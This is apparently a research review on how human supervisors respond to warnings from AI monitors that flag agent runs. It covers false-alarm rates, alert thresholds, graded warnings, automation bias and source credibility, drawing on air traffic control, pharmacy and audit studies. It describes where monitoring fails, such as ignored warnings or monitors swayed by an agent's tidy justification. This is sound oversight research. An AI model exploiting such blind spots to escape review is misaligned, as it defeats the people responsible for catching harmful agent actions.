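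In the first experiment, 56 students had to accept or ignore each alarm without being able to check it. They knew the system's accuracy from practice and from a table of its results. By the second half, students whose alarms were 10% true accepted about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were 70% or 90% true accepted almost all. In the groups whose alarms were true 50% of the time or less, the average acceptance rate roughly matched the share of true alarms, but individual rates did not. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 accepted some and ignored others, and 3 accepted nearly all. If an organisation's supervisors act on a third of warnings overall, a few of them may therefore be acting on most warnings while several ignore nearly all of them.

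The second experiment gave 80 new participants the option of checking alarms. Each check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but participants could not do their other work in the meantime. The habit of ignoring alarms almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most participants checked nearly all of them, and they made the right decision 98% of the time. They did worse, at 82% to 87%, when most alarms were true, because they often accepted alarms without checking. Because of the extra checking, participants in the groups where half or more of the alarms were false completed about a fifth less of their other work than similar groups had in the first experiment.

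Making the check take about 14 seconds hardly changed this pattern, but when participants had a third task, they ignored most alarms when only 10% of them were true, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Participants still usually checked alarms when 30% were true.

These results suggest that whether people can check a warning can matter more than its PPV, at least until they become busy. They also suggest that the 4 and 14 in the worked example apply to a bad channel, where supervisors can't quickly see what the agent did. A link to the relevant lines of the agent's log might help more than a stricter threshold. But the laboratory check was quick and infallible, whereas a supervisor may need half an hour to work out whether an agent's change to a program is dangerous, and may still get it wrong. The students also faced an alarm every few seconds for under half an hour, which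 is different from months of warnings in an ordinary job.

### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore true alerts

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. Laboratory studies often find it, but one of the better tests in real work did not. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close together. About 45% were false, and the share varied from 28% to 58%.

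Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored more of the true ones or responded to them later. The extra non-responses appear to have been correct dismissals. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, adds that a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. That paper compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

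The controllers' own view of the traffic probably explains much of the difference. They watch the aircraft on radar before any alert sounds, and many had already changed an aircraft's course by the time it did. They were like the students who could check, except that they had often checked in advance. Their alerts also had a PPV of 55%, and missing a true one could kill hundreds of people, so checking was worthwhile on almost any estimate of the effort involved. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the same controllers would treat alerts that were true 8% of the time.

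In one contrary result, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise. This combination is worrying because alerts should be most useful in these cases.

Some AI warnings resemble the ordinary radar case. For example, a developer can often tell at a glance whether a comment on code they wrote last week is right. But a supervisor warned about one of 10,000 agent runs has probably never seen that run and doesn't know what should have happened. The laboratory results without a checking option, or the controllers' hard-to-visualise conflicts, are a better guide to warnings like that.

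An alert can also be technically correct but useless. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) separates alarms with no justification from nuisance alarms, which are correct under the system's rules but continue after the air traffic controller has dealt with the problem. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that, for flights en route between airports, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts were nuisances. A PPV that counts such alerts as correct will make a system look better than its users find it. An AI monitor also raises a nuisance alarm when it reports a fault the developer is already fixing.

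### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on silence in papers from 2001 and 2004. In theory, compliance should depend on the share of warnings that are correct (the PPV), and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct (the negative predictive value). Someone who learns that an alarm often sounds for no reason would then still have good grounds to relax when it is quiet.

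When the AI gives no warning in the worked example, there is no problem 99.95% of the time under the sensitive setting and 99.85% of the time under the strict one. Supervisors would never notice that difference, even though the strict setting misses three times as many problems, but they would notice getting 85 warnings a day instead of 543.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

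The false-alarm group did worst at monitoring the gauge. They took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a fault, against 0.88 seconds for the group whose alarm missed faults and 0.82 seconds for the group with no alarm. They also told faults from normal readings less accurately than either group. Even so, these students responded to 93% of the true alarms. The cry-wolf effect mostly delayed their responses, apparently because they checked the gauge before answering.

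False alarms also reduced reliance. When the alarm was silent, the false-alarm group steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a fault. By contrast, students whose alarm often missed faults still answered it promptly when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may interrupt more, or that people notice them more easily than misses and lose trust in the whole system.

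The experiment gives only limited support for the conclusion that false alarms are worse than misses. The groups had about eight people each, and the difference in steering between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant. The false-alarm system went off in 72 of 80 trials, so its alarms gave the students almost no information. The experiment measured the students' performance, but in many workplaces one missed fault would do more harm than many slow responses.

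Manzey and colleagues did not find the crossover effect. In their first experiment, participants relied on the green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, regardless of how many false alarms they had seen. In the second, where they could check, a fall in the green light's accuracy from 98% to 93% led them to check about 40% of green lights. So people can be very sensitive to misses when they know about them.

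Supervisors of AI systems often don't know when a monitor has missed a problem. In the Dixon experiment, the screen flashed red or green after every trial, so each student soon learned about a missed fault. Supervisors may discover an agent's harmful change to a program months later, or never. They are likely to notice every false alarm but few of the misses, which gives a company an incentive to choose a stricter monitor than it should. The company can correct for this by having someone inspect a random sample of unflagged runs. The sample would have to be large if problems are as rare as in the example, where only about one unflagged run in 660 contains a problem under the strict setting.

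### Graded warnings

A system with one threshold treats a near-certain problem and a faint suspicion alike. It could instead tell the supervisor how likely the problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea in 1988 with "likelihood alarm displays", though on only four people. Participants steered a target while monitoring a set of numbers, and the display indicated how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The displays could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

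A later, larger experiment at a Berlin laboratory used the same simulated plant as Manzey and colleagues, but divided the system's alerts into red alarms, which were 88% true, and amber warnings, which were much less reliable. When participants could not check the alerts, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. Participants who saw the same alerts without grades responded to about two-thirds of them and made more errors. When checking was possible, the grades no longer reduced errors, but they saved time because participants accepted most red alarms without checking.

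Grading therefore moves the cry-wolf effect to the warnings least likely to be true, where it does the least harm, but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, the 85 strict warnings could be red and the 458 extra ones amber. The red warnings would keep their PPV of 41%, and supervisors who ignored every amber warning would miss 10 real problems a day.

Another experiment from the same laboratory suggests that the lower grades of warning may not be worth showing. It compared four systems with the same underlying accuracy. One had a low threshold, and 43% of its alarms were true. Another had a high threshold, and 69% of its alarms were true. The other two had three and four levels, counting the green light. Participants could not check whether the system was right. Those with the high-threshold system missed the fewest faulty containers. Their system flagged fewer of the faults, but they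 more than made up for this by acting on almost every alarm. Most participants with four levels ignored the lowest grade of warning, which in effect raised their system's threshold.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the reversal in the worked example, and the result supports it. But the conditions favoured the strict system. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty, so its alarms were mostly right, and missing a faulty container counted the same as a false alarm. When problems are rare, even a strict monitor may have a PPV below 50%. If a single miss could be disastrous, a company may have to keep the weaker warnings and find somebody to review them.

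A company could put the amber warnings through a second check first, instead of interrupting the same person with every warning. If that check passed 90% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones, the sensitive setting would produce about 40 true warnings and 50 false ones a day. That is as many false alarms as under the strict setting, but with about five more problems caught. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models may well misread the same log in the same way, so the company should measure the combined PPV before relying on the two checks together.

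Thresholds can also differ between groups of cases. Mamdani and colleagues explain that hospitals often set wide dose limits on infusion pumps to reduce alarms, which can let staff give some patients too much of a drug. The panel suggests using AI to identify patients who need unusual doses, so that limits can be wider for them and tighter for everyone else. The equivalent for agents would be a low threshold for runs that can access customer records or payments and a high one for runs in a test environment. The cost rule supports this, because L is far larger in the first group.

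Letting supervisors set their own thresholds is riskier. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 14 staff in a heart-surgery intensive-care unit, cites a recommendation from radiology research that both clinics and individual users should be able to adjust an AI system's threshold. A clinic has good reason to do so if its base rate differs from the rate at the hospital where the system was developed. But an individual who is behind with other work may choose a high threshold just to get fewer warnings, and colleagues who assume the monitor still catches 90% of problems will not know that it has changed.

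## Whether the supervisor weighs the evidence or goes by cues

Suppose a monitor reports that an AI agent may have deleted customer files. One developer opens the agent's log, finds that the files were temporary copies and closes the warning. Another remembers that the monitor's last dozen warnings were false and closes this one without reading it. A third sees the monitor's "high confidence" label on the warning and stops the agent, also without opening the log.

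The developer who closed the warning unread and the one who stopped the agent both went by a cue, so whether each decision was right depended on how reliable the cue was. Since about 1980, social psychologists have studied when people judge a message by cues and when they examine its content.

### The heuristic-systematic model

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model to explain this choice between heuristic and systematic processing. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) describes heuristic processing as applying rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best", to easily noticed cues, such as the sender's credentials or the number of arguments. People can follow these rules without realizing it.

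In the model, people making a judgement stop thinking once they are as confident as they want to be, a level called the sufficiency threshold. Thinking takes effort, so they try the cues first. If the cues don't make them confident enough, they turn to the evidence, provided they have the time and knowledge to understand it.

The model doesn't put numbers on confidence, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a developer who knows the monitor's record is 80% sure that a new warning is false. If the agent was working in a test environment, 75% may be enough, and the developer will dismiss the warning without reading it. If the agent could make payments, the developer may want to be 99% sure and will open the log. Even in the test environment, the developer would open the log if something lowered their confidence below 75%.

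People stop weighing the evidence when they feel confident, whether or not they are right. This could be a problem with language models, whose fluent writing may make people more confident than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but says the studies it found had not tested it directly.

Chaiken (1980) tested the model on students who read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a policy such as replacing semesters with trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the policy later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the administrator. Students who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more when the administrator was likeable, and the number of arguments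 made no difference.

People with little at stake will sometimes examine a message if it surprises them. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) found that participants who thought their task unimportant processed a message systematically only when its parts conflicted, while those who thought the task important did so either way. So a busy supervisor may read a warning closely when a normally unreliable monitor names a specific, alarming fact, but only if the supervisor sees that fact before closing the message.

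Cues and evidence can also both influence a judgment. Their effects can add up when they agree, but the evidence can outweigh a cue that conflicts with it. A cue can also bias how someone interprets the evidence, so that careful thought ends up supporting a first impression.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed at about the same time, makes a similar distinction between a central route, in which people think about the arguments, and a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) examined how the balance between the routes shifts with an issue's personal relevance. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, the main difference is that the elaboration likelihood model treats the two routes as alternatives, while their own model allows both to operate and interact. Management researchers who use Petty and Cacioppo's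 model instead describe it as a continuum from little thought to a lot.

### How a source can colour ambiguous evidence

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, asked people to judge a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. They told some participants that their group was small, that their opinions would matter a lot and that the machine would go on sale in their area. They told the others that their group was large, that individual opinions did not matter and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere.

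Everyone then read a favourable description of the machine, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The description's arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Two levels of importance, two sources and three kinds of argument made 12 combinations. Participants gave their opinion of the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

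| Importance of the task | Description | What influenced opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or ambiguous | The source alone |
| High | Clear, but at odds with the source's reputation | The arguments alone |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source's reputation | The source and the arguments, separately |
| High | Ambiguous | The source and the arguments, with the source also biasing how people read the arguments |

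The bias in the last row appeared in participants' lists of thoughts. Those who took the task seriously thought about the ambiguous description, but their thoughts were more favourable if they believed it came from *Consumer Reports* than if they believed it came from Kmart. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) describes a related experiment in which all the messages came from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source influenced sad students' opinions more than happy students', and it biased the sad students' thoughts.

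It is reasonable to trust *Consumer Reports* more than an advertisement, and to rely more on the source when the evidence is unclear. But people risk counting the source twice, once as a reason to believe the message and again when it affects how they read the evidence.

Suppose 41% of a monitor's warnings are correct, and the agent's log contains a line that is equally likely to appear whether or not there is a problem. The line provides no information, so a developer who reads it should still put the chance of a problem at 41%. But a developer who trusts the monitor may find the line suspicious and treat it as twice as likely to appear when there is a problem, which raises the estimate to 58%. A developer who distrusts the monitor may treat it as half as likely, which lowers the estimate to 26%. Both would believe that the log had confirmed their view.

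The experiment suggests that an AI system's reputation will matter most when its warnings are ambiguous. A pharmacist can usually settle a warning about a tenfold overdose by checking the package insert. A reviewer deciding whether a user's violent messages are a plan or fiction has much more room for interpretation. A language model's warning can also mix solid fact with speculation, much like the ambiguous description of the XT-100.

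Telling supervisors that a decision is important may get them to read the evidence, but it probably won't remove this bias, because participants who thought their task was important still showed it. This prediction still needs testing on AI warnings, because Chaiken and Maheswaran measured opinions about a product, and their participants did not have to act on those opinions or live with the consequences.

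Some evidence suggests that motivated people are better at choosing between cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which students learned from a poll that 80% of their peers supported or opposed a new exam policy. Students whom the policy would affect gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while the other students gave both polls similar weight. The equivalent for a supervisor would be to give more weight to a monitor's record over 1,000 warnings than to its record over the last ten.

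### Surveys of managers

In *How leaders are persuaded*, Li, Wu and Ma (2021) applied the elaboration likelihood model to 168 pairs of leaders and employees in Zhejiang, China. Employees rated their own expertise and how happy or enthusiastic they had felt at work during the past week. Leaders rated how far they endorsed the employee's suggestions, how obliged they felt to help the organisation, and how flexibly they thought. Li and colleagues treated expertise as information leaders would weigh through the central route, and mood as a peripheral cue.

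Expertise and mood were about equally associated with endorsement, with coefficients of 0.18 and 0.17. Adding both to the statistical model raised the share of variation in endorsement it explained from 7% to 15%. The employee's expertise was associated with endorsement only among leaders who felt a strong obligation to the organisation (0.21), and mood only among those who felt less obligation (0.38). Mood was also associated with endorsement mainly among leaders who thought less flexibly.

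This fits the idea that motivated managers pay more attention to substance, but Chaiken's model treats expertise as a cue too. A leader who thinks "she's an expert, so she must be right" has not examined the suggestion. The survey did not measure the quality of the suggestions, so we can't tell whether leaders weighed the arguments or relied on a more relevant cue than mood.

*A dual-process model of voice endorsement* (Duan, Zhou and Yu, 2022) found in a three-wave workplace survey that managers were more likely to endorse concerns and suggestions from employees who performed well or tended to take the initiative. Two kinds of trust statistically mediated these links. Cognition-based trust rests on judgements of someone's competence and reliability, while affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond. Supervisors can develop cognition-based trust in an AI monitor with a good record, but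 it is less clear whether they develop anything like affect-based trust in software.

Neither survey can show that an employee's qualities or mood caused the manager's response. In Li and colleagues' study, employees might have felt happier and more expert because their leaders adopted their suggestions. Leaders also rated their own sense of obligation and endorsement, so those who like to describe themselves favourably may score high on both. Collecting answers in waves, as Duan and colleagues did, helps establish which came first, but a good working relationship could still raise both trust and later endorsement.

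To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to show managers the same concern from different people, and concerns of different quality from the same person, as Chaiken and Maheswaran did with product descriptions.

### Deference to wrong AI advice

Supervisors can also trust an AI system too much. Researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the system did not flag it). Acting on a false alarm without enough checking is an error of commission.

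In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 US pharmacists. Each compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures and decided whether to accept or reject each bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from an AI system that was right 79% of the time. Half saw only whether the pills' features matched, and the others also saw a chart of how certain the system was.

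| Share of bottles that pharmacists rejected | No AI | AI without certainty chart | AI with certainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 5.4% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

Correct warnings helped pharmacists catch more wrong drugs, but false alarms roughly tripled the rate of needless rejections. Some of that increase may have come from the photographs, because the false alarms used images that had confused the AI system, and these may also have been harder for people to judge.

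The certainty chart reduced the harm from false alarms. It also appeared to help when the AI approved the wrong drug, with pharmacists catching 83.3% of these errors instead of 76.7%. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is two decisions out of 30.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study had no comparison group working unaided, so these figures don't show how many of the errors the suggestions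 caused.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

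NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors used the advice, though nobody required them to. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors. Training did not make the doctors immune to these errors, but the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without it, because all of them had received it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point deferred less than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier images, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it. The cadets' training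 may explain the difference, but they also took the survey three years later than the public and knew more about AI.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Cadets responded similarly to the AI and the human analyst, although other experiments comparing the two have produced mixed results.

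Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that neglect was much more common than deference. That figure is probably misleading. The comparison seems to include every easy trial with AI advice, so it would count people as rejecting the advice when they had already given the same correct answer and kept it.

People also defer more when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as the AI's output becomes harder to verify independently.

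According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working out the answer alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can also help. That is practical for a pharmacist who already has the prescription, but a company can't ask a developer to judge 10,000 agent runs before seeing which ones the monitor flagged.

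### How cues produce both neglect and deference

A supervisor who has learned that a monitor is usually wrong will tend to dismiss its warnings unread, including the correct ones. The same habit of judging warnings by the monitor's record can lead that supervisor to accept false warnings unread from another monitor that is usually right.

Making a monitor more accurate may therefore replace one error, ignoring correct warnings, with another, accepting false ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the share of a monitor's warnings that are correct (its PPV) rises from 41% to 95%, supervisors will probably act on more of the correct warnings, but they may also stop looking for the 5% of warnings that are false.

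Other cues can have similar effects. People often treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, although the less involved students in Chaiken's experiment did not. The number of arguments is a poor guide to the strength of an AI warning, because a language model can write six reasons almost as easily as two. A red label or a confident tone can also make a warning look stronger without adding evidence.

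Supervisors may choose whichever cue supports the conclusion they want. Chaiken and Ledgerwood call this defence motivation, and say that people usually believe they are being open-minded when they do it. A developer may dismiss a warning about their own code by deciding that the AI doesn't understand the project, but be much more willing to trust the AI when it criticises a rival's code.

Going by a cue can still be sensible. Lester and colleagues' AI system normally identified drugs with 98.46% accuracy, while the pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time without it. If those figures carried over to a real pharmacy, someone who always followed the AI might make fewer mistakes than someone who worked alone. But the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy to 79% for the experiment, and at that level always following it would have been worse than working alone. The best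 approach is to rely on the AI where it is more accurate and overrule it where the evidence shows it is wrong, which requires looking at the evidence at least some of the time.

Some supervisors respond wrongly for reasons other than cues: they read a warning carefully but misunderstand it, or they understand it but cannot act. An organisation that wants to fix the problem needs to know which cause applies.

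### Signs that a supervisor examined the evidence

The time a supervisor spends on a warning is easy to record but hard to interpret. A supervisor who dismisses a ten-page log in two seconds cannot have read it. But an expert may need only two seconds to recognise a harmless command, and a warning may stay open for ten minutes because its reader has stepped away. Auditors should compare each supervisor's times across similar warnings and check whether difficult cases take longer than easy ones.

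Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of the pharmacists in Lester and colleagues' experiment. The pharmacists looked at the AI's advice when it was available, but they looked at the photographs of the pills no less often. They spent longer on the photographs when the advice was wrong, which suggests they noticed a conflict and investigated it. Even so, they made more errors after false alarms than when working alone.

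The two papers also show why time is an ambiguous measure. Tsai and colleagues found the certainty chart made pharmacists look at the photographs longer, while Lester and colleagues found it shortened their overall decision times in most situations.

A record of what the supervisor opened is more informative. The auditor can check whether a developer opened the relevant lines of an agent's log before responding, or whether a pharmacist looked at the patient's kidney results before deciding on a prescription. Opening them only after the decision would suggest that the supervisor was looking for a justification. This measure will miss supervisors who weighed the evidence without opening it because they already knew the facts, and it will become less useful if supervisors learn that the organisation is tracking what they open.

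People can think hard about an issue and still be one-sided. In an experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, people who wanted to get along with a discussion partner listed as many thoughts about an issue as people who wanted to reach a correct opinion, but the first group's opinions ended up much closer to the partner's. An auditor who measured only the amount of thinking would have rated the two groups equally.

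The best sign that a supervisor weighs the evidence is that their response changes with its quality. Auditors can test this in an exercise with past cases whose answers they know. Experts first sort the cases by strength of evidence (strong, ambiguous or weak). The auditors then randomly label the warnings in each group "high confidence" or "low confidence" and compare how often supervisors act on them. The invented results below show two patterns.

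| Share of warnings acted on | Strong evidence | Ambiguous evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A, "high confidence" | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Supervisor A, "low confidence" | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Supervisor B, "high confidence" | 95% | 75% | 10% |
| Supervisor B, "low confidence" | 90% | 30% | 5% |

Supervisor A goes mostly by the label. Supervisor B examines the evidence but lets the label influence their judgment when a case is ambiguous, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's participants did. An exercise that used only clear cases would not reveal B's bias.

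One supervisor may not see enough cases of each kind to give a reliable result, so pooling results across a team may be better. The auditors should avoid putting false labels on live warnings, because false labels could cause harm and would teach supervisors to distrust accurate ones.

A gap between responses to correct and false warnings does not show that the AI helped, because the gap may be as large without it. In Lester and colleagues' study, pharmacists using the simpler version of the AI rejected 91.8% of the wrong drugs it flagged and 18.8% of the right ones, a gap of 73 percentage points. The gap was 76 points without the AI and 82 points with the version that included a certainty chart.

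Recording the supervisor's judgement before showing the warning gives a more direct measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes counting cases where someone starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong AI output. An auditor can measure neglect similarly by counting cases where a supervisor starts with the wrong answer and keeps it after a correct warning. Neither count should include cases where the supervisor and the AI agreed from the start.

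## Deciding who the warning comes from

An organisation can usually choose who a warning comes from. The same finding can reach a supervisor directly from the AI, from a person who has read it and agrees, or with a second system's confirmation. The choice matters because supervisors judge a warning partly by its source, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, as Chaiken and Maheswaran found.

A source's credibility depends on three things. Expertise is how likely the source is to know, trustworthiness is how accurately it reports what it knows, and perceived motive is why the receiver thinks the source raised the matter. An accountant who reports a colleague's expenses may be expert and honest, but their manager may still discount the report if the accountant and the colleague are competing for a promotion.

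In *The Valuation of Social Media Voice*, participants who imagined themselves as managers valued a proposal more highly if it came from an expert. People often treat AI systems as experts, but only in part of the job. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any earlier code analyser. But in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, he says they are still bad at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug. A supervisor could reasonably believe such a tool's report of a fault but doubt its claim that the fault is serious.

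Trustworthiness is harder to judge in an AI than in a person, because a language model can invent evidence without anyone intending to deceive. The people behind the software may also have motives, although the software itself has no promotion to win and no grudge. Stenberg concluded that the "big hype" around Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, was mostly marketing, and suspected that many people who sent curl AI-written reports wanted the reward money.

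### Secondhand reports at US companies

The best evidence on motive comes from human reporters. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) analysed over two million employee reports from US companies' internal reporting systems. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones.

*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, an earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog post by two of the researchers, describes reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded companies between 2004 and 2017. Management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. If managers substantiated 40% of firsthand reports, for example, they would substantiate about 59% of secondhand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) puts the difference at "nearly twice as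 likely", so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Managers may have substantiated more secondhand reports because those reports were better. People often complain about petty matters that affect them personally, but seldom report ones that affect someone else. Companies with more secondhand reports also had fewer lawsuits and government fines, perhaps because the reports helped managers fix real problems early. But well-run companies might simply get more secondhand reports and also have fewer lawsuits and fines.

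The researchers therefore ran experiments to test how managers saw the two kinds of report. Managers suspected that employees who reported firsthand were acting in their own interest. They found secondhand reports more credible because they assumed that people pass on only legitimate concerns. According to Harvard Business Review, managers also thought that secondhand reporters wanted to help and had vetted the information. Yet managers claimed to trust firsthand reports more. An organisation that wants to know which sources its supervisors believe should look at how they respond to reports, because they may say they trust one source more while actually believing another.

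These two explanations lead to opposite predictions about warnings from an AI. Suppose an AI system checks expense claims and warns that a sales director has charged the company for a family holiday. The system has never worked for the director and gains nothing from an investigation, so its lack of self-interest should make the warning more credible. But a person who passes on a concern has decided that it is worth the trouble and perhaps the risk. An AI can pass on 500 suspicions as easily as one, so its decision to raise a concern is much weaker evidence that the concern is serious.

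An AI with no stake in the outcome also has nothing to lose by being wrong. An employee who makes a false accusation may damage a working relationship or a career, and so has a reason to check first. An AI's operator has to supply that caution by setting a strict threshold or having someone review the warnings. If only 8% of a system's warnings are correct, they aren't worth believing just because the system has no grudge. All of this is a prediction, since Stubben and colleagues studied human reporters.

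### The same advice from an AI and a person

An AI's warnings are hard to compare with a colleague's in ordinary work because the two usually find different problems. Experimenters can instead show everyone the same advice and change only its stated source. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people give advice less weight because it comes from a computer, and "algorithm appreciation" when they give it more.

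*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a supervisor's decision. The details here come from the working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants, 170 senior staff at the four largest accounting firms with about four years' experience on average, audited an imaginary bank's estimate of its losses on bad loans. Evidence from their own firm indicated that the estimate was too low, which overstated the bank's earnings by $28 million. The bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, while the audit firm had used all three.

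The auditors received the same evidence and the same description of its accuracy, but some learned that it came from their firm's human valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property behind its loans by applying detailed market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgement. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's accounts.

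| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, evidence from human specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank used a more orderly method, auditors with AI evidence proposed a correction only 57% as large as auditors with human evidence did. When the bank relied on loan officers' judgement, the difference was small enough to be chance. The AI's warning had less influence when the bank had a neat defence, even though the bank had chosen favourable inputs in both cases. A monitor may have the same difficulty when it questions the work of an agent that has written a tidy justification.

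The auditors' stated opinions would not have revealed this. When asked whether their firm considered the source credible, those with AI evidence gave an average of 5.61 out of 7 and those with human evidence gave 5.92, not a significant difference. Both groups also credited the bank's orderly method with better evidence, but this significantly reduced the correction only when the contradicting evidence came from the AI.

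The result is less certain than the gap in the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers to questions about the source or the bank's method. When those people are included, the bank's method no longer has a significantly larger effect on auditors with AI evidence than on the others. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, and the experiment predates today's language models, so auditors who now work with AI every day may respond differently.

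Two related papers suggest that the effect of the label "AI" varies. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a later study by two members of the same team, in which people relied on an AI more or less depending on how a firm described the AI's ability to adapt. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, predicted that auditors would favour human specialists mostly when the explanation was vague and the auditors were not thinking hard about it. If they are right, the sender will matter less for a warning that names the file, the line and the missing check than for a warning that "something looks wrong".

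Managers also seem to prefer human advice. *Do managers trust AI?* reports an experiment in which 192 US managers considered advice from either a human or an AI. They showed a "discernible preference" for the human's advice. Managers who seldom compared themselves with other people were more willing to accept the AI's advice. The scenario was imagined, so the managers faced no consequences for ignoring either source.

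### Ethical advice from an AI superior

An AI may raise ethical concerns as well as technical ones. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,642 participants on how people respond to ethical advice. Participants imagined being employees whose boss was either a person or an algorithm, so the AI had authority over them.

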